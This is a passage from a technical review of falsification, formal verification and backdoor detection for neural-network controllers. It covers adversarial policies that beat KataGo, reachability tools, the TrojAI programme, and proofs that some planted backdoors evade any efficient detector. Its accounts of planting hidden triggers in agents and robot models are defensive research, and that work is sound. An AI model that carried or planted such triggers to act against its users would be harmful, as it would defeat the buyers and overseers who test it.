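Coverage affects only which inputs the search works on, not what counts as a violation. When an input makes the network behave in a way that earlier runs did not, the search prioritises it as a starting point for further optimisation. Using coverage this way is safer than treating a high coverage score as a reason to stop testing, because a misleading measure wastes some simulations but doesn't make the search report false failures.

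In an evaluation covering three control tasks and six specifications, the coverage-guided search outperformed two existing falsification methods. This supports the method as a whole, but some of the gain could come from exploring more widely. Comparing this search with one that prioritizes unusual trajectories, which a black-box tester can also observe, would isolate the value of the network's activations. Corso's team used a bonus for unusual trajectories to vary the crashes in adaptive stress testing.

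#### A reply to the critics

Some developers of newer criteria accept the criticism of neuron coverage but attribute its flaws to its focus on single units. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, instead measure coverage by the distribution of activations across a whole layer, including how they vary together. In the four-unit example, such a measure could show that units 1 and 4 have never been active at the same time. They found that their criterion was strongly related to the diversity of a test set, and that tests generated with it exposed more varied errors.

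Diverse tests are useful, especially when a search keeps finding the same failure, but they can still miss the only region where a controller fails. A coverage score also doesn't depend on the specification. Two controllers with the same network and the same tests get the same score, even if one has to stay 10 m behind the car ahead and the other 50 m.

### Opponents trained to cause failures

Reinforcement learning offers another way to use internal information. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make another agent, the victim, fail. It learns by playing repeatedly against the victim, whose network stays fixed.

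In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries with black-box access to their victims. The victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned games such as running past a blocker or kicking a ball past a goalkeeper. The adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victims, yet reliably beat them in several games without playing well. In one game, the blocker crumpled to the ground without touching the runner, and the runner fell over.

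The researchers inspected the victims' activations only after the search had found the failure, and this inspection helped to explain it. Activations against the adversaries differed markedly from those against normal opponents, which suggests that the victims failed because the adversaries' positions were unlike anything in training. A behavioural test supported this explanation. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim became much harder for the adversary to beat, although it also played worse against normal opponents.

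In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested whether internal access also improves the search. They gave adversaries the victim's internal state at every step, as well as the state of the game. These adversaries did better than black-box ones both early in training and at the end, plausibly because the victim's internal state contains information about its next action, which a black-box adversary has to infer from past behaviour.

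This use of internals is much less demanding than interpretation, because the adversary learns which activations are useful and nobody has to work out what they mean. It also doesn't require a smooth simulator, since reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients of the game. The drawback is that it produces a winning opponent without explaining why the victim loses.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

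The best-known attack of this kind targeted KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary was weak enough for human amateurs to beat.

The attack needed access to the output of KataGo's network, but not to its weights, gradients or activations. The researchers could give the network any board position and read its output, including the probability of each next move. The adversary chose its moves with a tree search, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. An ordinary Go program assumes during this search that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for positions that a strong player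 would avoid but KataGo would not.

The adversary trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. This gave it some wins to learn from at the start, much as testers can learn from the failures of an unfinished controller. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, which is still a very large amount and far more than the condenser's 62 simulations required.

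The winning strategy leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's. The adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones. Finding this weakness took access to KataGo's network and a great deal of computing. Once the pattern was known, human experts learned to use it without a computer's help and could consistently beat KataGo and other superhuman Go programs.

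Ordinary play had not exposed this weakness, although KataGo had played millions of games against itself. Its opponent in those games was always a similar program, which was unlikely to build or attack such rings. The search succeeded because it rewarded the adversary for beating this particular network rather than for playing good Go.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. One trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed from the known attack. Another alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo to beat them. The third used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries could still beat every defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

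## Can analysis of the weights prove that no violation exists?

Neither a search nor a statistical limit can rule out violations altogether. Doing so requires reasoning about whole sets of inputs instead of testing them one at a time. White-box access makes this possible because a network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps, and a program can calculate what each step does to a range of values.

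### Pushing bounds through a network

Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units. Its output is

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the requirement is that *u* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces every number with a range:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. Each unit turns negative values into 0, so its output lies between 0 and 1.
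3. The sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is over the limit, but the true maximum of *u* is 1, so this is a false alarm. The first unit outputs 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so they can't both output 1 for the same input. Interval arithmetic gives 2 because it treats the two units as independent.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the false alarm. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so *u* is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so *u* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

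A better kind of bound gets the same answer here without splitting. Instead of a range, the program records a straight line that the unit's output never rises above. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most 0.5*z* + 0.5. Applying this to both units gives

u ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines preserve the connection between the two units. In larger networks even linear bounds are often too loose, so leading verifiers combine them with splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes this combination, called branch and bound. When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits either the input range or the behaviour of one unit and computes new bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved the requirement for every part or found a counterexample.

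### How hard is the problem?

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of them in practice, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Sasaki and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, a result that applies to ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but deciding whether one exists may take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

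A benchmark in the yearly competition for verifying networks without a plant shows why verification is difficult. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark turns a 3-SAT logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has *v* yes-or-no variables and *c* conditions, and the network has *v* inputs and *c* + 2*v* hidden units. One output reaches 1 only when the inputs satisfy every condition, and a second output rises above 0 if any input is not 0 or 1. Finding an input that brings the first output to 1 without raising the second above 0 means solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

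Many practical cases are much easier. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters. The tool also settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, within a limit of about two minutes per question. When researchers first posed these questions, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. Its developers built it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code.

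Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one verdict that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers. When an output is extremely close to the limit, the verdict can depend on which software runs the network.

### From one command to a whole run

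A bound on one command does not show that a car keeps its distance. For that, engineers use reachability analysis, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach from given starting states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact set is generally intractable when the plant is nonlinear and the controller is a network. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one, in a loop:

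1. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the current set.
2. Bound the states that the plant can reach under those commands before the next command.
3. Check the new set against the requirement, then repeat from step 1 with the new set.

If no set along the way contains an unsafe state, the tool has proved the requirement for that length of time.

The bounds can widen at every step. Suppose a cart should stop in the middle of a rail. Its position *x* is its distance from the middle in metres, and every 0.1 seconds the controller sets its speed to −5*x* metres per second. The next position is *x* + 0.1 × (−5*x*) = 0.5*x*, so the cart halves its distance from the middle at each step. A tool that bounds the position and the command separately ignores the fact that the cart always moves towards the middle. If the cart is within 1 m of the middle, its speed is between −5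 and 5 m/s, so it can move up to 0.5 m, and the tool's bound on its distance from the middle grows to 1.5 m.

| Steps | Largest true distance from the middle | Bound from separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 3 cm | 7.6 m |
| 10 | 1 mm | 58 m |

After one second, the cart has almost stopped, but the bound still includes positions off the rail. A tool that records the command as −5*x* instead of a range computes the true distances.

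The shape a tool uses to enclose the possible states also affects how much it overestimates them. Suppose the states fill a square and the plant's motion rotates it by 45 degrees at each step. After one step, the smallest upright box around the square has sides 1.41 times as long as the square's. If the tool starts each step from the previous step's box, the box's sides are 16 times as long as the square's after a full turn, even though the real square is back where it started. Akinwande and colleagues call this wrapping error. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early closed-loop tools often overestimated the reachable states significantly. Newer tools reduce the error by using more flexible shapes or by following linear bounds across several steps.

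### Results from closed-loop tools

In the 2026 ARCH-COMP category for neural network controllers, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks containing 23 test cases. At least one tool proved the requirement in 15 cases and found a violation in seven. One of the 15 proofs covers only a reduced set of starting states. The remaining case, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, is undecided. The results list only proofs, violations and undecided cases, not time-outs. The next table shows a selection, with a dash where a tool has no listed result.

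| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.12 s | Proved, 0.49 s |
| Airplane | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | – | Violated, 1.9 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | Undecided, 5.6 s | Proved, 67 s | – | Proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Undecided |
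| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Undecided |
| Cart-pole | Proved for fewer starting states, 227 s | Undecided, 6.5 s | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided, 95 s | – | – | Undecided |

The cruise controller's proof took at most about three seconds, compared with 25 minutes for a search of 1,500 one-second simulations. When the network and the plant model are this small, proving safety can be faster than searching for a violation.

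The times for immrax are not quite comparable, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of every tenth of a second. This can change the verdict. On a single-pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation with continuous updates, while the other three tools proved the original version safe.

The tools also use falsification. CORA begins by simulating random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA applies reachability analysis to that run to check that the violation isn't a numerical error in the simulation. It attempts a proof only if it finds no violation. CROWN-Reach also searches for violations by sampling. JuliaReach picks a promising starting point, such as the highest permitted value of every variable, and computes bounds around the single run that starts there. In a benchmark on avoiding aircraft collisions, CORA and CROWN-Reach found each of the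 five violations in about 0.2 seconds or less.

Proofs often depend on splitting the set of starting states into small boxes. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, six of them uncertain at the start. Splitting each of the 12 variables into eight parts would give about 69 billion boxes. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces the problem by combining forward analysis with backward analysis, which finds the earlier states that could lead to a given set.

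Long runs with frequent commands are also difficult. The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, gives 500 commands in its ten-second test, compared with 50 for the cruise controller. CORA succeeded only after reducing the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting states by volume. JuliaReach succeeded on the quadrotor only after reducing six ranges to 1% of their width, which leaves one trillionth of the volume.

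The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained one on sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times as fast as the other.

Better splitting also helps. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, can split the set of states at any moment in a run, not only at the start. They tested it on 12 cases from the 2025 competition, simplified so that time moves in discrete steps. The requirement appears to hold in eight of these cases, and CLIPPER proved it in six, leaving the quadrotor and the docking manoeuvre undecided. It computed reachable sets for the other four cases. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on the cruise controller, compared with 111 seconds for an older tool, OVERTVerify.

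### Cameras and large networks

Reachability analysis needs a mathematical model of everything that happens between a command and the next observation. A few short equations are enough for the cruise controller, but for a controller that steers by camera, the model must also describe how the scene becomes an image, which no simple equation does.

One workaround is to replace the camera with a generative network that produces an image from a few numbers. A benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition does this for a taxiing aircraft. The generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Its image feeds into the controller, so the verifier can treat the two as one network with four inputs. Any proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, which might not include unusual glare on a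 real runway. The benchmark also tests only whether the steering command stays close to the output of a simple formula, not whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

Size is the other obstacle. The controllers in the closed-loop competition have at most 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The robot model π0.5 is more than 20 times as large as the biggest network in the competition for isolated networks. The vision transformers in that competition have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their designers kept them small to make verification feasible. Present closed-loop tools are far from being able to prove that a robot controlled by π0.5 never knocks over a glass.

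### Safety for an unlimited time

A proof that a controller is safe for five seconds doesn't cover the rest of a car journey, which has no fixed length. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method that avoids this problem by not following the run through time. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. It needs an existing proof that any controller that follows the envelope stays safe forever. This proof must be in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving facts about programs that control physical systems. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses a permitted action.

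Here is a simplified envelope for cruise control. A car is gaining on a slower one at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs a gap of more than 10 m to avoid a collision. If the controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, keeping the same speed uses up 1 m of the gap, so the envelope permits this only when the gap is more than 11 m. Full braking is always permitted. Every permitted action leads from one safe state to another, so the same argument applies at every later step. The network analysis covers a single command, so errors do not accumulate over time.

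Braking distances depend on the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, run a standard verifier, and check any counterexamples against the original curve. For one of their aircraft networks, the straight lines alone produced false counterexamples, and the proof could be completed only after the exact check ruled them out.

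For cruise control, the method took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove safety or list all the counterexamples. The team also analysed eight networks, each with 270 ReLU units, that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft in level flight. Two were safe, with proofs that took about 17 and 21 minutes. The other six were unsafe. For each of these, finding the first counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes, and listing them all took four to five and a half hours. In one counterexample, a network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two proofs don't cover cases where the other aircraft is climbing or descending, and a partial search of those cases found counterexamples for these networks too.

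The main drawback is that someone must first find an envelope and prove it safe, which requires a good understanding of the plant. The envelope may also be stricter than necessary, so a network that chooses a forbidden action loses its guarantee but may still avoid a collision.

### When a proof attempt is inconclusive

An undecided result means that the computed set includes an unsafe state, but the closed loop may never reach that state, just as the output of the two-unit network never reaches 2. Akinwande and colleagues state that an inconclusive result does not imply that a system is unsafe. In the competition, JuliaReach couldn't decide the quadrotor case, but CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it safe. CORA couldn't decide one of the double-pendulum cases, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it safe. Counting undecided cases as failures would therefore classify some safe controllers as unsafe.

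An undecided case may also contain a violation. Simulations of the docking manoeuvre show no problem, and JuliaReach proved it safe when the range of the spacecraft's initial velocities was half as wide. A violation could still exist at the faster initial velocities.

Engineers can use undecided results to choose where to search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) does this for controllers written as ordinary program code, with a neural network as the model of the plant. The tool sorts groups of runs into safe, unsafe and uncertain, much as Part-X does with regions of the input space. It uses guaranteed bounds on the robustness value, whereas Part-X uses a fitted statistical model. It then discards the safe groups and runs a falsification search on the rest for violations in the original system. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, this reduced the time needed to find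 violations by up to 98%.

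## Which approach finds failures hidden behind rare triggers?

The hardest case for a search is a hidden trigger, a rare input pattern that switches a controller into different behaviour. Suppose an input has four segments, and the controller fails only if each segment falls within a narrow band that covers 1% of its range. A random input meets all four conditions once in 100⁴, or 100 million, tries. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester needs about 300 million runs for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. At one second per run, that takes about 9.5 years on one machine.

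A guided search can find a failure this rare if the robustness value falls as the input gets closer to a violation. If every correct segment lowered the value a little, the search could find the segments one at a time, with about 100 tries for each and 400 in total. With a hidden trigger, the value can't guide the search this way, because the controller behaves normally until the whole trigger is present. An input with three correct segments therefore has the same robustness value as one with none.

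A safety proof would rule out triggers too, but present tools can provide one only for small networks.

### A hand-written example

The best-known real case is Volkswagen's software for passing emissions tests, which was written by hand. Diesel cars that met the limits in the laboratory emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* explains that the onboard computer must sometimes sacrifice performance or efficiency to curb a diesel engine's emissions, which gave Volkswagen a motive to cheat.

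Regulators measured emissions at the tailpipe while the car ran through a standard test. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, argue that this black-box, standardised testing made cheating possible, because software could recognise the test. In a talk transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Felix Domke, a co-author of the study, describes finding an "acoustic function" in the engine software that controls the emissions equipment based on the car's speed, the time since the engine started and other signals. To confirm this, Domke drove a Volkswagen through the test cycle and logged the data. A Fiat 500X used a simpler method, running its emissions controls only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, which is roughly as long as many tests.

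Road tests exposed the discrepancy easily because the failure happened in ordinary driving and the rare condition was the laboratory test. A search that varied the driving pattern would have found it within a few runs. A learned controller with a planted trigger, however, usually behaves safely in ordinary driving and fails only under a rare condition.

Road tests could not show why emissions were high, since a faulty part might have had the same effect. Researchers found the mechanism by analyzing the firmware, the software stored in the engine's computer. They could then search for it automatically in other cars. *How They Did It* reports a potential defeat device in more than 400 of about 900 firmware images, spanning eight years. The tool looked for known kinds of defeat device, and it worked on code that, unlike a neural network, has a separate instruction for a condition such as "engine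 running for less than 1,600 seconds".

### Backdoors in learned controllers

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a network, usually by tampering with its training. *TrojDRL* (2019) showed that an attacker with access to the training process could plant hidden behaviours in reinforcement learning agents without affecting their rewards on normal inputs. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea describe the attacker's goal as making the agent reliably take a particular action whenever it observes the trigger. Engineers who download a trained network, or pay another company to train one, can seldom check the training themselves.

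Robot models that follow written instructions are vulnerable too. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested four vision-language-action models on four sets of tasks. When the trigger was present, the backdoored models failed the original task in 93.4% of trials on average. A clean version of OpenVLA failed in 32.3% of trials with the same trigger, and clean versions of the other three models failed in about 6% to 9%. The attack could also make the robots carry out a movement the attacker chose, with average success rates of 75% to 80%.

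*AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, measures normal performance separately from attack success. For attacks meant only to stop the robot from finishing its task, it counts every failure with the trigger present as a successful attack, so without a clean model for comparison, OpenVLA's ordinary failures would look like evidence of a backdoor. An acceptance test that never includes the trigger measures only normal performance, which an attacker has good reason to keep high.

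### Reconstructing the trigger

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The organisers trained 19,264 networks for tasks such as recognising images, processing text and controlling simulated agents, and planted backdoors in about half. Research teams built detectors using some of these networks, and were told which ones had backdoors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then tested the detectors on other networks that the teams never saw. The set-up imitates the position of a buyer who has a finished network but no control over its training.

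The teams settled on two main approaches. One was trigger inversion, in which a detector tries to reconstruct the trigger. It picks an output that an attacker might want, then uses gradients to search for a small change to ordinary inputs that produces that output. If the same small change works on many different inputs, the network may have a backdoor.

This search works on the network's internal scores, so it can have a gradient to follow even where a closed-loop search has none. Suppose a network scores "brake" at 5 and "accelerate" at 1, and the car takes the action with the higher score. With half the trigger present, the scores might be 4.6 and 1.5. The car still brakes, so the robustness value is the same, but the search can follow the change in scores toward the full trigger.

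Trigger inversion takes a lot of computing, partly because the attacker's chosen output is unknown. One detector, K-Arm, divides its computing time among the possible outputs according to its progress on each, much like the bandit algorithm for falsifying formulas. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two methods that try every output.

With controllers, a trigger's effect also takes time to appear. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) reports that a triggered agent's performance declines over many steps, and that the first step is hard to tell from normal behaviour. The researchers found it safer to wait at least 40 steps before checking the agent's total reward. Testing each candidate trigger therefore requires a stretch of simulation instead of a single pass through the network.

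Reconstructing a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. Networks can also learn misleading shortcuts from their data, and adversarial policies exploit weaknesses in agents that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues say that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme. An accidental trigger is still a failure for a safety engineer to fix, and is a false alarm only for someone trying to decide whether the supplier is honest.

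### Classifying the whole network

The alternative is to classify networks by their weights. Researchers train a classifier on many networks known to be clean or backdoored, using either the weights themselves or statistics such as the largest weight and the spread of weights in each layer. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents one such method, which needs no knowledge of the trigger or the network's outputs. Weight analysis can also be fast. One team's detector processed a whole round of reinforcement-learning agents in about ten minutes.

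A classifier that compares weights position by position could mistake a reordered network for a different one, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. The 20 units in one layer of the cruise-control network, for example, could appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders without affecting the car. One remedy is to sort the weights by size first. For small image networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. But for some networks that all started from the same pretrained model, sorting lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80, because their units already matched and sorting removed useful information.

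The result of weight classification is also less useful to an engineer. It is a probability, whereas trigger inversion can produce an input that anyone can run to check the failure.

The next table compares the two approaches by AUROC on three TrojAI rounds. The object-detection rounds are especially relevant to cars because some backdoors made such networks miss a plainly visible object.

| Round | Linear classifier on weights | Trigger inversion |
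|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

In the last of these rounds, the linear classifier did hardly better than guessing, and a detector based on weight statistics reached only 0.75. Another method also failed in that round, and Reese and colleagues suggest that the triggers may have been too varied to leave a consistent pattern in the weights. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially on larger networks. Weight analysis worked best on small networks when the teams had many known examples.

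### Results for simulated agents

Four TrojAI rounds, with 1,912 networks in total, involved agents trained by reinforcement learning. In LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and must avoid squares of lava. The trigger changes the agent's observation into one that the game never produces, so no search over game levels could find it. In the later rounds, the trigger could occur during normal play but rarely would. The closest to a real controller is Safety Gymnasium, in which a wheeled robot navigates with a simulated laser scanner. The trigger there is a particular pattern of movement by objects around the robot.

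The next table gives results for the three later rounds. The averages include only detectors that met a minimum standard, so they don't show how a typical detector performed.

| Round | What a triggered agent does | Networks tested | Detectors that met the standard | Their average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | Walks into lava | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | Goes to the wrong object | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
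| Safety Gymnasium | Drives at an obstacle | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These results are much better than random simulation could achieve with a rare trigger. However, about half the networks in the test had backdoors, which makes the results less reassuring for a buyer. If backdoors were rare, most alarms would be false, as with warnings of rare failures. For example, if one network in 100 had a backdoor, and a detector caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of clean networks, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

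Detection was also harder for more successful agents. In Safety Gymnasium, detectors classified 94% of agents correctly when the agent's success rate was below 98.5%, and 84% when it was higher. Detectors were also less accurate on deeper networks. An attacker who wants a customer to accept a controller will try to deliver one that works well, so the more successful agents may be the more realistic test cases.

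#### Reading how an agent judges its surroundings

*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of internal inspection, which does not need the trigger. For each ordinary observation, the detector calculates how small changes would affect the agent's preferred action and its estimate of future reward. A classifier then checks these gradients for unusual patterns. In one LavaWorld example, a clean agent's attribution map showed lava counting against a move towards it. A backdoored agent's map showed no such effect, even though the agent still avoided the lava.

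### How well do detectors transfer?

Acharya's detector also gave the best evidence that a method can work beyond the networks it was built for. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without retuning. However, the two environments are similar, since both are grid games in which a triggered agent walks into lava.

Detectors for image classifiers transferred less well. When the organisers ran detectors from one round on networks from two others, most did poorly, including some that had done well in their own round. One team's detectors became more general over successive rounds. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text.

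The agents' networks were also tiny. Those in Safety Gymnasium take up about one megabyte each, far less than a robot model such as π0.5. TrojAI did not test vision-language-action models, but its language-model results are relevant because many robot models contain a language model. In an early language-model round, where a trigger produced a fixed piece of text, several detectors scored perfectly. The organisers then made the triggered behaviour more varied, and every detector in the last round scored below 0.6.

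A trigger that works only some of the time may be harder to detect. Researchers took four detectors with perfect scores on language models and tested them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Less reliable triggers made little difference on smaller question-answering networks, where the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

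Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat any practical detector, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They consider a supplier who trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. In their example, a bank buys a network that decides on loans, and the supplier secretly sells applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

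The theorem has separate parts for testers with black-box and white-box access.

| Tester's access | Classifiers covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any | Nobody can forge a digital signature in a feasible time |
| White-box | Those trained with random Fourier features | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points are hard |
| White-box | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network is hard |

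A digital signature is a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The black-box backdoor stays inactive unless the input carries a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to find an input that reveals the backdoor. At a common level of security, this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around 10²² years at a billion simulations per second. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help the tester make new ones.

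The white-box result is more surprising because it holds even if the client has the weights and the training data. It covers two training methods in which the network's hidden layer consists of random numbers. The supplier trains the network on the agreed data by the agreed method and tampers only with those numbers. Under the assumptions in the table, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size) can tell the tampered network from a clean one.

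#### What the theorem leaves open

The white-box result does not cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, and most learned controllers are networks of this kind. The theorem also applies to classifiers that judge one input at a time, not to agents in a closed loop. To trigger a backdoor in a camera-based controller, an attacker might have to produce exact pixel values despite sensor noise, and the proof does not address whether that is possible. The theorem also does not imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many of them.

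Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve through the labels of poisoned training data alone. If training on a set of labelled examples can teach a network to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training to get a network that also recognises it. The limit does not apply to the backdoors in Goldwasser's theorem, because there the attacker tampers with the random numbers. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing the rule behind a trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest part.

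The white-box result limits the kind of proof described in the previous section, because it implies that no efficient, sound verifier can prove that the clean networks are robust to small changes in their inputs. Such a verifier would never prove this for a backdoored network, so its results would distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with size, so it does not affect proofs about the cruise controller or other small networks, where an exhaustive analysis can still succeed.

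#### Removing the danger without finding the trigger

Because detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The client could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the supplier ran the agreed method. This does not help if the client also relies on the supplier to choose the method. Further training might disrupt a backdoor, but the researchers show that the signature-based kind can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the client knows how large a change the trigger makes, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it.

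TrojAI's teams had only partial success in removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that the teams' methods could reduce a backdoor's effect, but that nobody could be certain a repaired network was free of backdoors.

Engineers can also restrict what a controller does. If they have a proven control envelope, a simple program can check every command and replace any forbidden one, for example with full braking. A trigger could still make the car drive badly, but it could not make the car leave the safe states, as long as the real car behaves as the proof assumes.

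## What if the specification or the simulator is wrong?

A control envelope protects a car only if the rule captures what safety requires and the model behind it matches the real car. Falsification depends on the same two assumptions, because it can find only violations of written requirements in a modelled world. In Corso and colleagues' terms, a controller can pass verification, which proves that it meets its requirements, but fail validation, which checks that it serves its purpose where it will operate.

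### A requirement that errs both ways

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system whose perception uses neural networks. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. In STL, their safety requirement is

always (distance − 2.5 > 0)

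The distance was measured from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, but its side is only 0.95 m away. A minimum distance of 2.5 m therefore requires 0.4 m of space in front of the car and 1.55 m beside it.

Suppose the car approaches at 40 km/h, brakes hard and stops with its bumper 0.5 m from the pedestrian. The measured distance never falls below 2.6 m, so the robustness value is 0.1 and this dangerous run satisfies the requirement. Now suppose the car is standing still and the pedestrian walks past its side, 1 m away. The measured distance falls to 1.95 m and the robustness value to −0.55, so this harmless run is a counterexample. On the test track, some of the breaches were likewise approaches from the side that the researchers did not consider near-collisions.

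A different measure can also miss failures. Time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, accounts for how fast the car is approaching. In the one track run in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy, the lowest time to collision was 2.1 seconds, because the car was inching forward and the distance was still measured from its centre. A limit of 1.5 seconds would have missed that collision and flagged six runs without one.

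### Mining and refining requirements

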